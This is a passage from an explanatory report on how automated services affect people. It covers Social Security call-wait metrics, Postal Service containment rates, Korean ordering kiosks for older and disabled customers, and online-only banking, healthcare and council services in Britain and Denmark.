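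Nearly all of the difference between 59 minutes and the published 15 comes from counting callback waits as zero. Averaging the 59 minutes over everyone who spoke to an employee gives about 17 minutes, close to the published figure. Counting the callback waits in full gives about 95 minutes between asking for an employee and speaking to one.

Nextgov reports that the agency and its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably. Few people would guess that a two-hour wait for a callback counted as no wait at all. There is still a case for the agency's definition, because people waiting for a callback can do other things and are better off than people on hold.

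About 25 million calls ended without service. In most of them, the caller hung up while on hold, missed the agency's three attempts to ring back or never got the promised call. In March 2025, callers who abandoned the queue had waited 38 minutes on average, nearly twice that month's published average of 20. When a caller gives up, her wait is left out of the average and everyone behind her moves up the queue, so the published figure can improve because people are leaving. The 25 million are calls, so someone who gave up four times before getting through accounts for four of them. Nobody knows how many people never got through.

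The survey has a similar gap because the agency offered it only to people who had spoken to an employee. Of the callers who responded, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. The agency collected opinions of the automated service through its website, which people who telephone may not use.

The agency also changed which figures it published. In March 2025, its website gave hold times and callback times. In July it removed them and kept the average speed of answer and counts of calls the system had served or automated. KFF Health News reported that Bisignano told Congress the old wait times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That might be true, but those times could have helped callers decide whether to hold or travel to an office.

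### The case for the agency

The auditors recalculated the agency's published figures, found them accurate, and concluded that the service had improved. The agency served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. A new phone platform let some queues hold up to 40,000 calls, whereas the old one started turning people away at about 12,000 across all queues.

The less flattering figures also improved. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the average callback time from 109 minutes to 62. The number of calls abandoned in the queue each month fell from 1.6 million to 911,000. But in January 2025, callers who held waited an hour and 40 minutes, as a new law affecting over 3 million beneficiaries brought a surge of calls.

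Estimates of how much automation grew differ. The auditors reported that it handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million in fiscal 2025. But until April 2025 the Social Security Administration counted each response from its software, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about an office address could count twice. Figures the agency sent to Congress in 2026 imply that automation handled only about 2 million calls a month after it corrected its method. The same figures show about 960,000 a month in 2024, three times the auditors' number. By those figures automation roughly doubled, and the 65% rise in callers served may be somewhat too high.

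The figures sent to Congress also include better evidence in the agency's favor, because it doesn't depend on how callbacks are timed. The national number received about 48 million calls from October to April in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Employees on that line served 16.3 million callers in the 2024 period and 22.9 million in the 2026 period, and the share of calls answered rose from 55% to 75%.

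The chatbot can't account for most of that improvement. Over the year to April 2026, the number of callers served by employees rose by 31%, while the number served by automation fell by nearly half, partly because of the corrected counting. In July 2025 the agency also began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the national number, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month.

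Those employees had other work to do, and by early 2026 field-office staff were serving 20% fewer telephone callers than two years before. Across the national number and the local offices combined, employees served about 12% more callers, compared with the 40% increase on the national number alone. People who visited an office waited 21 minutes on average, down from 30, so these figures show no sign that the faster phone line made visitors wait longer.

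### Shorter waits and repeated calls in 2026

Waits have since fallen further. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026, compared with 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. The 34-minute figure covers only October to April, when waits were long; the agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives a full-year average of 27.6 minutes. In October 2026 the agency announced that its full-year average was 5.6 minutes, that there had been no busy messages for six months, and that 40% of calls were handled automatically, as summarised in *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

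An average wait of 0.6 minutes could mean that nearly everyone got straight through or, if the agency still counts callbacks as zero, that many people were waiting to be called back. In January the Social Security Administration (2026) reported that self-service or callbacks now resolved 90% of calls, but that figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how many callers waited for a callback.

Democratic senators and claimants' advocates dispute the improvement. Both have an interest in doing so, since the senators oppose the administration that cut the agency's staff, and the advocates want more staff and easier access for themselves. *Democrats say cuts to social security have caused 'customer service chaos'* (Sainato, 2026) reported the senators' finding in April that waits were more than ten times as long as the agency claimed on its website. In May, the Office of Representative Scanlon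 (2026) argued in a letter that moving staff to the phones appeared to have worsened backlogs elsewhere. By the agency's count, however, pending disability claims had fallen by 32% in two years. Bisignano dismissed the criticism in an interview, saying that "people boo at Yankee Stadium, even when they're winning" (ABC News, *After long waits at the Social Security Administration*, 2026).

Advocates also complain about what happens after someone answers. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), from the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR, surveyed 187 people who represent claimants. More than 70% said they typically needed at least three contacts to resolve a client's problem. Several complained that the system sent their calls to a distant office whose staff couldn't deal with the case, and one from Vermont thought that waits might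 well be shorter but that callers still weren't getting help. Representatives see the hardest cases, so most callers probably do better than this. But the average speed of answer doesn't reflect repeat calls, because a claimant who has to call three times and gets through promptly each time is counted as three quick answers.

### What counts as a contained call

Organisations often judge an automated line by its containment rate, the share of calls that end without a transfer to a human. If a line takes 100 calls and transfers 22, its containment rate is 78%. Some of the other 78 callers will have got what they wanted, but others may have hung up in frustration or believed a wrong answer. Someone who calls twice and gives up both times adds two contained calls to the figure.

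The Postal Service's containment rate was 78% in the eight months to May 2021, up from 62% in fiscal 2018 and close to its target of 80%. The auditors concluded that the rate was overstated, because the Postal Service counted everyone who hung up on the automated system as successfully contained, even if they had not got an answer. It also recorded whether callers stayed for the closing thank-you message, and most contained callers did not. But many satisfied people hang up as soon as they hear when their parcel is coming, and the record could not distinguish them from people who had lost patience.

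The way the system sorted calls may have made its results look even better. It filed every new call as a general inquiry and changed the category only if the caller's choices called for it. General inquiries made up nearly half of all calls and had the highest containment rate of any category, at 93%. Callers who gave up at the first menu would presumably have stayed in that category, so the 93% may include many of them. Calls that needed a specialist often had containment rates below 5%, which the auditors approved of because those callers were reaching someone who could help.

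Still, the service probably did improve as containment rose. Containment rose most in parcel tracking, from 48% to 72%, and a machine can read out a delivery date as well as a clerk can. The share of surveyed callers who were very or mostly satisfied rose from 44% in fiscal 2019 to 57% in fiscal 2020, and fewer needed to call more than once. Yet 26% were very dissatisfied, and nearly four in ten had not resolved their issue. The survey went only to people who had reached the end of the automated process, and about 694,000 completed it in a year with more than 90 million calls. It therefore tended to miss the callers whom the containment rate had wrongly counted as successes.

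The Postal Service had a strong financial reason to want a high containment rate. An employee's time on a tracking call cost about $5.91, and in fiscal 2020 the automated system kept nearly 12 million such calls from reaching an employee, saving close to $69 million. The auditors called it "essential" to maximise containment. A manager can raise the rate either by improving the system's answers or by making employees harder to reach.

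The auditors recommended separate rates for completed and abandoned calls, and the Postal Service agreed to introduce the necessary reporting by the end of 2022. Separate rates would reveal callers who hang up at the second menu, but would still count a call as complete if the caller listened to the wrong answer and stayed on until the thank-you message.

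## Where do self-service kiosks fail older customers and people who read with difficulty?

People who struggle with a phone menu do so in private, but those who struggle with a kiosk, a self-service touchscreen for ordering and paying, often have strangers waiting behind them. Much of the evidence comes from South Korea, where kiosks spread fast. The share of Korean food businesses with automated ordering rose from 1.5% in 2019 to 12.9% in 2024, according to KMA's *New Accessibility Mandate for Automated Kiosks* (2026), and just over half of those businesses used kiosks. Most restaurants therefore still had someone taking orders, but kiosks were much more common in fast-food chains. *Elderly Users' Emotional and Behavioral Responses to Self-Service Technology in Fast-Food Restaurants* (Nam, Kim and Jung, 2023) reports that more than 98% of KFC's Korean restaurants had them by 2020.

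### An order, step by step

A Korean design guide for kiosks, *무인정보단말기 UI 가이드*, divides an order into a start screen, a main choice, options, a check, payment and a closing screen. At a counter, a 75-year-old woman who wanted a hamburger and a coffee would ask for both in one sentence.

The kiosk may first ask an older customer whether she is eating in or taking the food away, using the English word "takeout" spelled in Korean letters. She may read Korean well, sound the word out and still not know what it means. Words such as "set" and "topping" can confuse her later in the same way. The guide has an appendix on terminology, so it evidently treats the wording as something that needs attention. For someone with low literacy, ordinary Korean words are slow to read too.

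Then she has to find the food. If the hamburger and the coffee are behind different tabs, she must guess the right tab for each and work out how to get back when she guesses wrong. On a paper menu she could see both at once. Small type makes the search harder if her eyesight is poor, but larger type leaves room for fewer items, so she may have to go through more screens. For each item, she must then answer questions about size, sides and extras, most of which a cashier would skip.

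If a kiosk clears the order after a short time without a touch, a slow reader can lose it while still reading. Pressing the wrong button can also clear the order. *뒤에 사람 줄 서 있는데 손은 덜덜* (장, 2026) describes older customers in Seoul having to start again. The screens also differ from shop to shop, so practice in one café may not help much in the next. A 74-year-old customer told 장 that the hardest moments were paying and feeling watched by the people behind.

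A customer with only cash doesn't learn that the kiosk takes only cards until she reaches the payment screen. If she then leaves without buying anything, she doesn't appear in the shop's sales figures, much as callers who hung up weren't included in the Social Security Administration's average wait time.

### What customers complained about

In 2020 the Korea Consumer Agency surveyed 300 people aged 65 and over who had bought something online or used a kiosk in the past year. Han and Kim report in the newspaper Asia Economy that 245 of them had used kiosks. These users found kiosks in shops hardest, followed by those in hospitals and restaurants. The survey excluded people who avoid both kiosks and online shopping, so its results probably understate the difficulty for older people as a whole.

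South Korea's health ministry surveyed 540 disabled people between October 2024 and January 2025. Of the 277 who had used kiosks, 161 (58.1%) had trouble with them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Most disabled users still find self-service kiosks difficult to use, says survey* (2025). The table lists their reasons alongside the older customers' complaints.

| Difficulty | 245 kiosk users aged 65 and over | 161 disabled people who had trouble with kiosks |
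|---|---|---|
| Too many or too complex steps | 51.4% | Not reported separately |
| Finding the right button | 51.0% | 26.1% |
| Pressure from people waiting | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| Hard-to-see text or pictures | 44.1% | 5% (small type only) |

The older customers could give several answers, but the disabled respondents seem to have given only their main reason, since their answers add up to less than 100%. That would explain why so few disabled respondents mentioned small type, which may have bothered many of them without being their worst problem. Even so, about half of each group named the people waiting, a problem unrelated to the screen itself.

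Asia Economy's headline about the survey, *Eight Out of Ten People with Disabilities Find Kiosk Ordering Difficult*, is misleading. The figure comes from the 161 people who had already reported trouble, 80.1% of whom named ordering machines. That is about 129 people, or slightly under half of the disabled kiosk users in the survey.

Of all 277 users, 44.8% preferred ordering from staff and 20.6% preferred a machine. The share preferring staff was higher among wheelchair users (61.5%) and people with impaired sight (72.3%). Some disabled people would still rather use the machine. A deaf customer, for instance, may find a screen easier than talking across a noisy counter. Most older people neither use a wheelchair nor have seriously impaired sight, so these figures don't measure what older people in general want.

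### How a queue makes people give up

Nam and colleagues looked more closely at what upsets older customers. In May 2022 they gave paper questionnaires to 100 South Koreans aged 60 to 79, mostly at places such as senior centres. All had used kiosks in fast-food restaurants. The participants read descriptions of kiosk use, looked at pictures and rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The researchers estimated how strongly each possible cause was associated with helplessness and with social anxiety, meaning discomfort at being judged by others.

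Feeling short of time had the strongest link with both anxiety (a coefficient of 0.32, where zero would mean no link) and helplessness (0.45). People who found kiosks easy to use, or thought the process simple, reported less of both feelings. Poor physical condition and crowding made no significant difference.

The result for crowding may be compatible with the complaints about people waiting, though the two seem to conflict. If a queue upsets people mainly by making them hurry, most of its effect would appear in the statistical model under time pressure rather than crowding. A restaurant can also be packed without anyone standing behind the customer. The respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, so the study can't show whether time pressure caused the anxiety or anxious people felt more rushed.

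The more socially anxious people were, the more they tended to ask staff for help, watch how other customers managed, or give up on the kiosk, and the three links were almost equally strong. Staff may never notice the people who give up and leave. Nam and colleagues think people in South Korea may worry more about how they appear to others than people in more individualistic countries do, so the effect could be weaker elsewhere.

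Most of these respondents managed reasonably well, though 81 of the 100 were under 70. Fifty-seven said they finished an order within three minutes, and only seven needed seven minutes or more.

### Changing the menu

If simplicity reduces distress, a better menu should help. *Designing self-ordering kiosk for older adults* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Sungkyunkwan University with 60 people over 65. Each participant used one of four kiosk versions, which combined two screen styles with two menu structures. The screen either looked like a paper menu or had the plain, flat style of most modern apps. The menu was either layered, with items inside categories that people opened, or linear, with all the choices in a single sequence.

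Participants finished faster with the paper look than with the flat one, and found it easier. They were also faster with the linear menu, and fastest when it was combined with the paper look. With the linear menu, fewer people asked for help, and participants felt more capable and thought the kiosk more useful. These two feelings accounted for their greater willingness to use it again.

The experiment was small, with about 15 people per version if the groups were equal. It had no younger participants, so we can't tell whether they would find a linear menu tedious. But the researchers chose which design each person used, so the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys. It suggests that the layout, rather than age, causes some requests for help.

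### How much of this is about reading?

None of these studies tested how well people read. Nam and colleagues' 100 respondents were unusually well educated. Seventy-nine had been to college or university, and only four had stopped at middle school or earlier. Asia Economy reported that 28.2% of disabled people who avoided machines said they had difficulty understanding how to use them. That difficulty could equally reflect weak reading, unfamiliarity with the machines or bad design.

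The OECD found a wide gap in skills between older and younger adults in South Korea, which makes age and literacy particularly hard to separate there. Some of the difficulties that the kiosk surveys record as age-related may therefore come from trouble with reading, which larger type would do little to fix. A study would need to compare good and poor readers of the same age to tell the two apart.

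### The duty to provide accessible kiosks

South Korea's disability discrimination law began requiring accessible kiosks in public bodies, schools and hospitals in January 2024. Since January 2026, the requirement has applied to most other premises of at least 50 square metres. According to KMA, an accessible kiosk needs features such as voice guidance, braille or raised buttons, and an adjustable screen or height. The European Union has also set minimum standards for self-service payment terminals. US disability law has no detailed technical standard for kiosks.

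Anyone who knows of a breach can complain to the National Human Rights Commission. A business that ignores an order to correct the breach can be fined up to 30 million won, more than eight times the average price of a standing kiosk.

The law's exceptions are broad. 손 (2026), in *의무화해 놓고 예외 조항 수두룩*, lists shops under 50 square metres, small ordering devices fixed to tables, and premises with a bell for calling staff. KMA describes the bell exception more narrowly, saying that businesses exempt because of their floor space, staff numbers or sales can provide a bell, assistive devices or staff help. The Digital Inclusion Act also covers kiosks and accepts helper staff as one way to comply. In January 2026, a disability-rights group filed a constitutional complaint arguing that such exceptions defeat the law's guarantee of equal access.

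The official map showed 3,482 accessible kiosks in South Korea by 3 July 2026, according to 손. The country had 536,602 kiosks of all kinds in 2023, more than 150 times as many. The comparison doesn't give a compliance rate, because the total includes kiosks in exempt shops and in shops that comply by providing staff. Nobody seems to know how many shops have a bell, or whether anyone comes when a customer rings it.

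There had been no official complaints either, which 손 attributes partly to poor publicity about how to complain. In the ministry's survey, only 51.1% of disabled people knew about the duty, compared with 78.7% of the institutions that had to carry it out. So the lack of complaints is weak evidence that customers are satisfied.

### What shopkeepers say about the cost

Small businesses say they support the aim but can't afford accessible kiosks. Asia Economy's *A 30 Million Won Fine for Stores Without Installation* gives an average price of 3.56 million won for a standing kiosk, and 손 reports that an accessible one costs about twice as much as an ordinary one. A woman who had run a café in Seoul for 20 years had paid 2 million won for her kiosk and had never heard of the new rule. A small-business federation wanted the rule postponed indefinitely.

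The government offered to pay 70% of the cost of an accessible kiosk. If one costs about 7 million won, the shop would pay roughly 2 million, which is less than the average price of an ordinary kiosk. But shops installed no accessible kiosks under the scheme in 2023 and fewer than 200 in 2024, which Asia Economy blames on poor promotion. Their objection to the cost is therefore partly that the subsidy reached so few of them. One-person shops also complained that they would have to replace their floors, according to Asia Economy's *Revising the Disability Discrimination Act to Alleviate Burdens on Small Self-Employed Businesses*.

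Providing staff instead may cost even more. *How employees of Korean franchise restaurants perceive older adult kiosk accessibility* (Jang and Kim, 2026) cites a survey in which 71.7% of franchise owners said they adopted kiosks mainly to cut labour costs. A shop that pays someone to stand beside the kiosk loses much of that saving.

### A better machine or a nearby employee?

Jang and Kim interviewed 12 employees of Korean restaurant chains in spring 2024, from store managers to head-office staff. Their two main concerns were that kiosks lack face-to-face service and can't handle unexpected situations, problems that a better menu wouldn't fix. One employee mentioned customers who need details about ingredients that are hard to find on the screen. Another described people who found after paying that they hadn't received a discount, which only a manager could put right.

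Disabled people also gave priority to staff. In the ministry's survey, 78.7% of people with impaired sight and 64.6% of wheelchair users said that staff support or a call bell would improve access. But a bell is awkward for customers who already feel watched, because ringing it draws attention to them. Even when an employee comes over to help with the screen, the same queue may still be waiting behind them.

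When an employee takes the order at a counter, the customer doesn't have to read or use a screen. This probably helps people with low literacy more than any improvement to the kiosk would, although voice guidance could help those who understand spoken instructions. Older people who read well may need only a shorter, plainer menu, and many would presumably rather order without asking for help. The features KMA lists deal mainly with sight and reach. They don't simplify the menu, so an expensive accessible kiosk could still have the layered design that participants in the Sungkyunkwan study found slower.

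One of Jang and Kim's interviewees feared that showing fewer items would annoy younger customers, who like to see many options at once, and called this a risk of "reverse discrimination". This is only one employee's impression, but people who order quickly would plausibly dislike extra steps. A kiosk can offer both designs. One that 장 photographed in Seoul has two easy-use modes, which appear after the customer presses a help button. Customers have to notice that button first, so it might be better to start with the simple menu and let faster customers switch to the full one.

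Training might help some people. The Korea Times (2026) reports that local authorities run classes in digital skills, and that some send buses fitted with kiosks to older people in rural areas. These efforts seem more promising than the Korea Consumer Agency's kiosk lessons, which Han and Kim found on its website. People who struggle with screens are unlikely to look there. But even a good lesson can't cover every shop's menu or make the people waiting in line more patient.

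Whether a shop can spare an employee to help depends largely on its sales. One interviewee had part-time workers who cleaned the restaurant and helped older customers with the kiosks, but said quieter branches could hardly afford this. Others saw kiosks as temporary. One expected phones and AI to replace them, and another said the company's "ultimate goal is to eliminate kiosks". If they are right, a shopkeeper who buys an accessible machine now may not have long to recover the cost.

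## What happens when a service can be reached only through an app or a website?

Customers who can't work a kiosk can sometimes get help from an employee, but people who get stuck on a website at home must find a relative to help or go without, unless someone answers the telephone. Most older people in Britain now use the internet for something, which makes it easy to underestimate how many people this problem affects.

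Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026) divides people aged 65 and over in England into four groups. The older people's charity used 2023 and 2024 data from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, which surveys thousands of people every two years. The last two columns cover what people had done in the previous three months.

| Group | Share | Number | Banked online | Managed healthcare online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
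| Digitally included | 15% | 1.6 million | 100% | 100% |
| Partially included | 47% | 5.2 million | 82% | 56% |
| Partially excluded | 25% | 2.7 million | 31% | 23% |
| Excluded (never online) | 13% | 1.4 million | 0% | 0% |

About 1.4 million people never go online. Counting only them leaves out, on the same figures, about 2.8 million people who go online but don't bank there and about 4.4 million who go online but don't manage their healthcare there. Everyone in the partially included group uses email, so most definitions would count them as internet users. But fewer than half of them go online when they are out, so a parking app may exclude people who can use a website at home.

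The 15% figure is probably too pessimistic. Age UK seems to have defined the top group as people who had used email, managed money and healthcare, and looked up government services within three months. A skilled user who had been well and had no reason to look up government services would be placed in the group below. The survey recorded what people did, and some could have done more if they had needed to. Age UK also did not break the groups down by reading ability, so its results can't show how many people were held back by low literacy.

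### When the bank branch closes

Age UK, citing the consumer group Which?, reports that 6,871 UK bank branches have closed since January 2015, 69% of those open at the time. Customers can still phone their bank or use a post office, and some towns have a banking hub, a counter that several banks share. The hubs don't offer everything a branch did. In its *Financial Inclusion Report*, the UK government promises 350 of them, or about one for every 20 branches that closed. Only 31% of people over 85 bank online, compared with 61% of all people over 65.

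Measuring what customers lose is harder, because banks tend to close branches where many customers have already moved online. Jiang, Yu and Zhang's *Bank competition amid digital disruption* (2026) avoids this problem by studying the spread of 3G mobile networks, which made it practical to bank by phone and reached different US counties at different times. 3G might still have gone to places where banking was changing anyway, so an earlier draft of the paper (2022) checked the results using lightning. Lightning raises the cost of maintaining a network and so slows its construction, but it has no obvious effect on banks. The results held when the draft used lightning strikes to predict where 3G would arrive late.

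Once 3G covered a county, the number of bank branches fell by 1.4% while the number of banks serving the area rose by 2.7%. Banks that depended little on branches competed by cutting prices. Those with many branches kept more of them open but charged more, since customers who wanted to bank in person now had fewer places to go. People under 45 became 24.9% less likely to be unbanked (without an account) or underbanked (with an account but still dependent on services such as payday lenders), while people over 45 became 12.6% more likely to be in one of these groups. For people over 45 in households with incomes below $30,000, the increase was more than 31%, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

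These are relative changes, and "over 45" includes many people decades away from a pension. In the draft's economic model, the share of older households with no account rose by only 0.15 percentage points. Older savers lost mainly because they paid more and had less convenient access. Those who still have a branch may also earn less interest. *The Decline of Bank Branching*, which covers the United States from 2001 to 2023, finds that banks keep branches where savers are less sensitive to interest rates, because they can pay those savers less.

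*When Your Bank Leaves Town* (Moreno-Martinez, Sanchez del Villar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of losing staff. The researchers used Norwegian tax records to follow people whose bank had closed its last office in their municipality. Two years later, these people's financial wealth was 3% (about $2,000) lower than it would otherwise have been, after allowing for local economic conditions and trends at each bank. The researchers attribute part of the loss to "soft information", meaning what staff know about a client that isn't in the records. Unemployment also rose among these clients, so some of the loss may have come through their work, but people outside the labour force lost wealth too. The sample stopped at age 75 and the results differed between younger and older people, so the 3% is not an estimate for pensioners.

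People don't always lose their accounts when bank branches close. In Italy, Mariani, Orame and Supino (2025) found that the share of households with a deposit account rose between 2006 and 2016 because post offices more than made up for the banks. After 2016, the banks' digital services supported the increase, though older households used them less. In Spain, Martínez de Ibarreta, Ruíz-Rúa and colleagues found in *Banking digitalization in Spain* that people in areas with fewer branches were more likely to bank online. Some of them had presumably been able to do so already and just needed a push. But people who have an online account can't necessarily manage it alone.

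### Parking, trains, doctors and the council

When a car park takes payment only through an app, a driver must download it, register and enter card details. Age UK spoke to Andrew, an 82-year-old who banks and shops online at home but won't make payments over his phone's data connection. He said he "would look elsewhere" if he came to such a car park. He can do that in Hertfordshire, where most car parks he uses have a payment machine or read his number plate, but at a hospital he might have no choice. Nobody seems to have measured how many trips people abandon for this reason.

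Rail passengers can lose money as well as convenience. One told Age UK that a man in the ticket office had pointed out an earlier train that was £10 cheaper, which the passenger didn't think a computer would have mentioned. A website can list cheaper trains, but the passenger has to think to look for them. Only 19% of people over 65 had bought public transport tickets online in the previous three months, and even in the digitally included group, only 46% had.

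In England, the help available to patients who can't book medical appointments online depends on the surgery. Some receptionists fill in the online form for them, while others send them back to the website. David, a 73-year-old with no email address, rang his surgery and heard a long recorded message about using a computer. The receptionist he eventually reached was reluctant to book him in and said someone would message him. Half an hour later, a colleague rang and arranged an appointment without difficulty. The surgery's records would presumably show that he rang and was seen in the usual way, but David told Age UK that the experience had put him off asking again.

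The possible harm is greater in healthcare than in a car park. Age UK cites England's health safety investigators, who have linked digital exclusion to missed appointments and delayed care. People over 85, who tend to need doctors most, are the least likely to manage their healthcare online (24%, compared with 55% of those aged 65 to 74).

But online booking can also get more people to the doctor. In Montevideo, researchers worked with the Uruguayan government on a digital appointment system for health screening and randomly assigned 47,600 eligible women to different invitations or none. *Increasing the Take-Up of Public Health Services* reports that 5.5% of the women invited to book online attended within 16 weeks, compared with 1.9% of those who received no invitation. Inviting women to book with their clinic in the usual way produced half as many visits as the online invitation. Because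 the trial added online booking to the existing ways of booking, it is good evidence for offering that option but provides little evidence about the effects of closing the others.

Online services also suit some people who have trouble using offices or telephones. A housebound patient can order a repeat prescription without asking anyone for a lift, and the deaf claimant whom Indiana insisted on interviewing by telephone would have been better off with a form. Dolores Taylor, the Alaskan pensioner, lived a flight away from the nearest office that could help, so a working website would have been more useful to her than to most people, and being locked out of it was a bigger problem.

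Councils have moved applications for housing support, council tax help and Blue Badges (parking permits for disabled people) online. Many still accept applications by other routes but publicise them badly. One caller who asked about a Blue Badge told Age UK that the council had sent them to the website and given no phone number. Disabled people are more likely than others to be partly or wholly excluded from online services. Someone who can't complete the form loses the permit and perhaps the trips that depend on it. Age UK's evidence is a set of complaints, so the number of people who miss out is unknown.

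### Compulsory self-service in Denmark

Denmark made online self-service and digital post compulsory in stages between 2012 and 2015. According to borger.dk's *Mandatory self-service*, the rule covers everyone able to use the systems. People who have difficulties can contact the relevant authority.

Use rose, and *The Exercise of Mandate*, by Yasuoka, Nielsen and Iversen, treats compulsion as an important reason for Denmark's success in digital government. One of the three worked for the Danish government's digital agency. In 2025, 81% of the citizens surveyed about Digital Post were satisfied or very satisfied, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*. That is a good result for a system people have to use, and makes it hard to argue that compulsion left most Danes worse off.

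*Digitalisering og administrative byrder* is a study of people applying for pensions and parental leave, based on interviews, surveys and observation. It found that compulsory self-service initially increased the effort for many applicants. The authorities then reduced that effort by automating parts of the process, analysing data on how people used the service and giving applicants better information. Much of the trouble therefore came from a design the agencies could fix, and they could have looked for the problems before making self-service compulsory.

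In *Digital by default*, Schou and Pors study the people whom Denmark's digital welfare system excludes, and observe that the system places new demands on citizens who are already disadvantaged. Figures on use can't show how many of them lost money, because use was bound to rise once it was compulsory, and the figures also include applications that relatives make for someone else.

### The people who log in for someone else

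Lloyds Bank estimates that about 11 million people in the UK, almost a fifth of adults, help somebody else with digital banking. *Hidden Heroes* (2026), by Devon Fields Consulting, cites this estimate. The consultancy also surveyed 849 helpers, but the sample was not nationally representative. LINK, which funded the survey, runs Britain's cash machine network and so has an interest in people who don't bank online.

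Helpers most often assisted a parent (30%), a partner (26%) or a friend or neighbour (22%). Of the people they helped, 45% were over 65, but a quarter were adults under 34, so the problem isn't limited to old age. The most common task was checking a balance. Most helpers also had jobs. One woman in north-east England took two hours out of her working day whenever her partially sighted mother needed to go to the bank.

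Devon Fields Consulting values all this help at almost £4 billion a year. It took the midpoint of each band of hours in the survey, multiplied it by £12.21 an hour, and scaled the result up to 11 million helpers. That is an average of about two and a half hours a month each, but most helpers do less, and the 10% who spend more than ten hours a month account for around two-fifths of the total. Some of the people they help would also have needed help with a paper statement, so only part of the £4 billion is a cost of going digital.

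Over half of the helpers (54%) had no formal authority to act. About a quarter (26%) knew the other person's passwords or security codes, and 17% logged in on the person's behalf from their own device. This may break the bank's terms, and one helper worried about being blamed if money went missing. Even helpers with a lasting power of attorney, a legal document that lets them manage someone's affairs, were more likely than others to be using the person's passwords. Banks generally design their apps for one independent customer, so using the password may be the only way for an attorney to get access. Lees, a researcher at the charity Money and Mental Health, reports that people have had poor experiences with the official ways of giving a relative access.

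A shared password makes financial abuse easier to commit and harder to spot. If a son pays his mother's gas bill from her phone every month and one day sends himself £500, the bank receives the correct code from a familiar device. A cashier might have noticed that she looked unsure. The survey can't show how often this happens because it questioned the helpers, who would be unlikely to admit it. But a quarter of them feared that the person they helped might turn to someone untrustworthy or unreliable if they weren't available.

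People who rely on helpers also give up privacy. A nephew who books his aunt's medical appointments finds out what is wrong with her, and one who reads her bank statements knows what she spends and who she gives money to. When Arvind, 79, tells organisations that he doesn't have a computer, they ask whether a grandchild or neighbour could help. He told Age UK that he didn't think this was something to ask of a neighbour. This kind of help is also fragile, because 62% of the helpers in the survey were the only person helping.

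Banks can't tell from their records that a helper is logging in for a customer, just as the pension office couldn't tell that a nephew had filed the widow's claim. Most helpers (61%) use the other person's own device, so the bank doesn't even see an unfamiliar phone. Cynthia, who is 90 and has never done anything online, told Age UK that her nephew does her online banking. A bank that counted active online customers before deciding whether to close a branch would count her as someone who could do without it. Closing the branch would leave more people needing someone to bank online for them, and those log-ins would make the next closure look even safer.

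Interviewers can ask people whether they have help going online, which log-in records don't show. In the ageing survey, 66% of the partially excluded group said they had help some or all of the time.

### Will the problem fade?

Many people expect this problem to solve itself as the generation that grew up without the internet dies, and there is some good evidence for this. *Cohort Differences in Internet Use Amongst Older Adults* (Knowles, Steptoe and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the previous round of the same ageing survey, conducted mostly in 2022, 97.7% of people aged 50 to 64 used the internet at least monthly, as did 91.1% of those aged 65 to 79, but only 65.7% of those aged 80 and over.

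Health, mobility, cognitive ability, education, wealth and several other factors together explained only 16.3% of this gap, which suggests that poor health in old age is not the main obstacle. Fewer than 5% of people over 80 said their eyesight kept them from using the internet more, and even fewer cited other health problems. Knowles and colleagues suspect that how old people were when they first encountered the internet matters more, along with whether their friends took it up. They also argue that many older people stay offline because they prefer to, and that researchers shouldn't assume they are missing out. That is a fair point about social media, but less so about a pension or a Blue Badge, which become harder to get offline as the alternatives disappear.

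If the difference is generational and people now aged 65 to 79 keep their present habits, the share of over-80s who never go online would fall from about a third to 7.5%. But they would also keep their habit of not using the internet for some services. In Age UK's figures, 28% of people aged 65 to 74 hadn't banked online in the previous three months, and 45% hadn't managed their healthcare online. So even on this optimistic assumption, the number of people who never go online would shrink much faster than the number who go online but don't use these services there.

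People who use the internet now may also stop later. Knowles and colleagues compared different people at one point in time, so they couldn't tell who had stopped using the internet. Their survey also left out care homes, where many of the frailest people live. The three factors most strongly linked to the gap were education, paid work and cognitive ability, which tends to decline with age, but each accounted for less than 8% of it. Caroline Abrahams, Age UK's director, expects that illness or cost will eventually force even some lifelong users to stop (Age UK, 2026). The Centre for Ageing Better adds that people no longer get workplace training once they leave work.

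The technology also keeps changing. One helper set up online banking for a woman who had trouble getting about, which made life easier for her until the app was updated and they had to start again. Elizabeth, who is 64 and has a science degree, told Age UK that she was taking a break from some of her volunteering because she couldn't keep up with the technology. She had found it "pretty simple" when she became a charity ambassador 14 years earlier. Today's confident 50-year-olds may be no better prepared for whatever replaces the screens they learned on.

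Training can slow this down. Jiang and colleagues calculate that subsidising older savers' move to digital banking would be a cost-effective way to reduce their losses. That seems most promising for the middle groups, who already have devices and some experience. But Age UK accepts in its *Digital Champions Programme C2 Evaluation Report* (2026) that for some learners the realistic aim is to use the internet with continuing support. These learners will need a helper or a member of staff, which is why Age UK wants the law to guarantee offline access to essential services.

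Waiting for a new generation helps people with low literacy even less. In the OECD's survey, about a quarter of people aged 16 to 25 had low literacy or numeracy. Most of them have probably used a smartphone since childhood, but they may still be unable to follow a letter about their benefits when they are 80.

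## How can people's needs be left out of an objective without anyone intending it?

Cynthia is 90, and her nephew does her online banking. If her bank counted her as an active online customer, it might close her branch without anyone there meaning to harm her. The count would be part of the bank's objective. An objective here is whatever an organisation builds, trains or manages a system to achieve, including the figures it uses to judge success.

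An overall success rate can hide large differences between groups. In an invented example, an agency deals with 1,000 people, of whom 800 would find a machine easy to use and 200 would not. Its staff resolve 80% of cases in both groups. A machine would resolve 95% of cases among the 800 but only 30% among the 200.

| Cases resolved | Staff for everyone | Machine for everyone | Machine for the 800, staff for the 200 |
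|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 800 who find the machine easy | 640 | 760 | 760 |
| Among the 200 who don't | 160 | 60 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | 820 | 920 |

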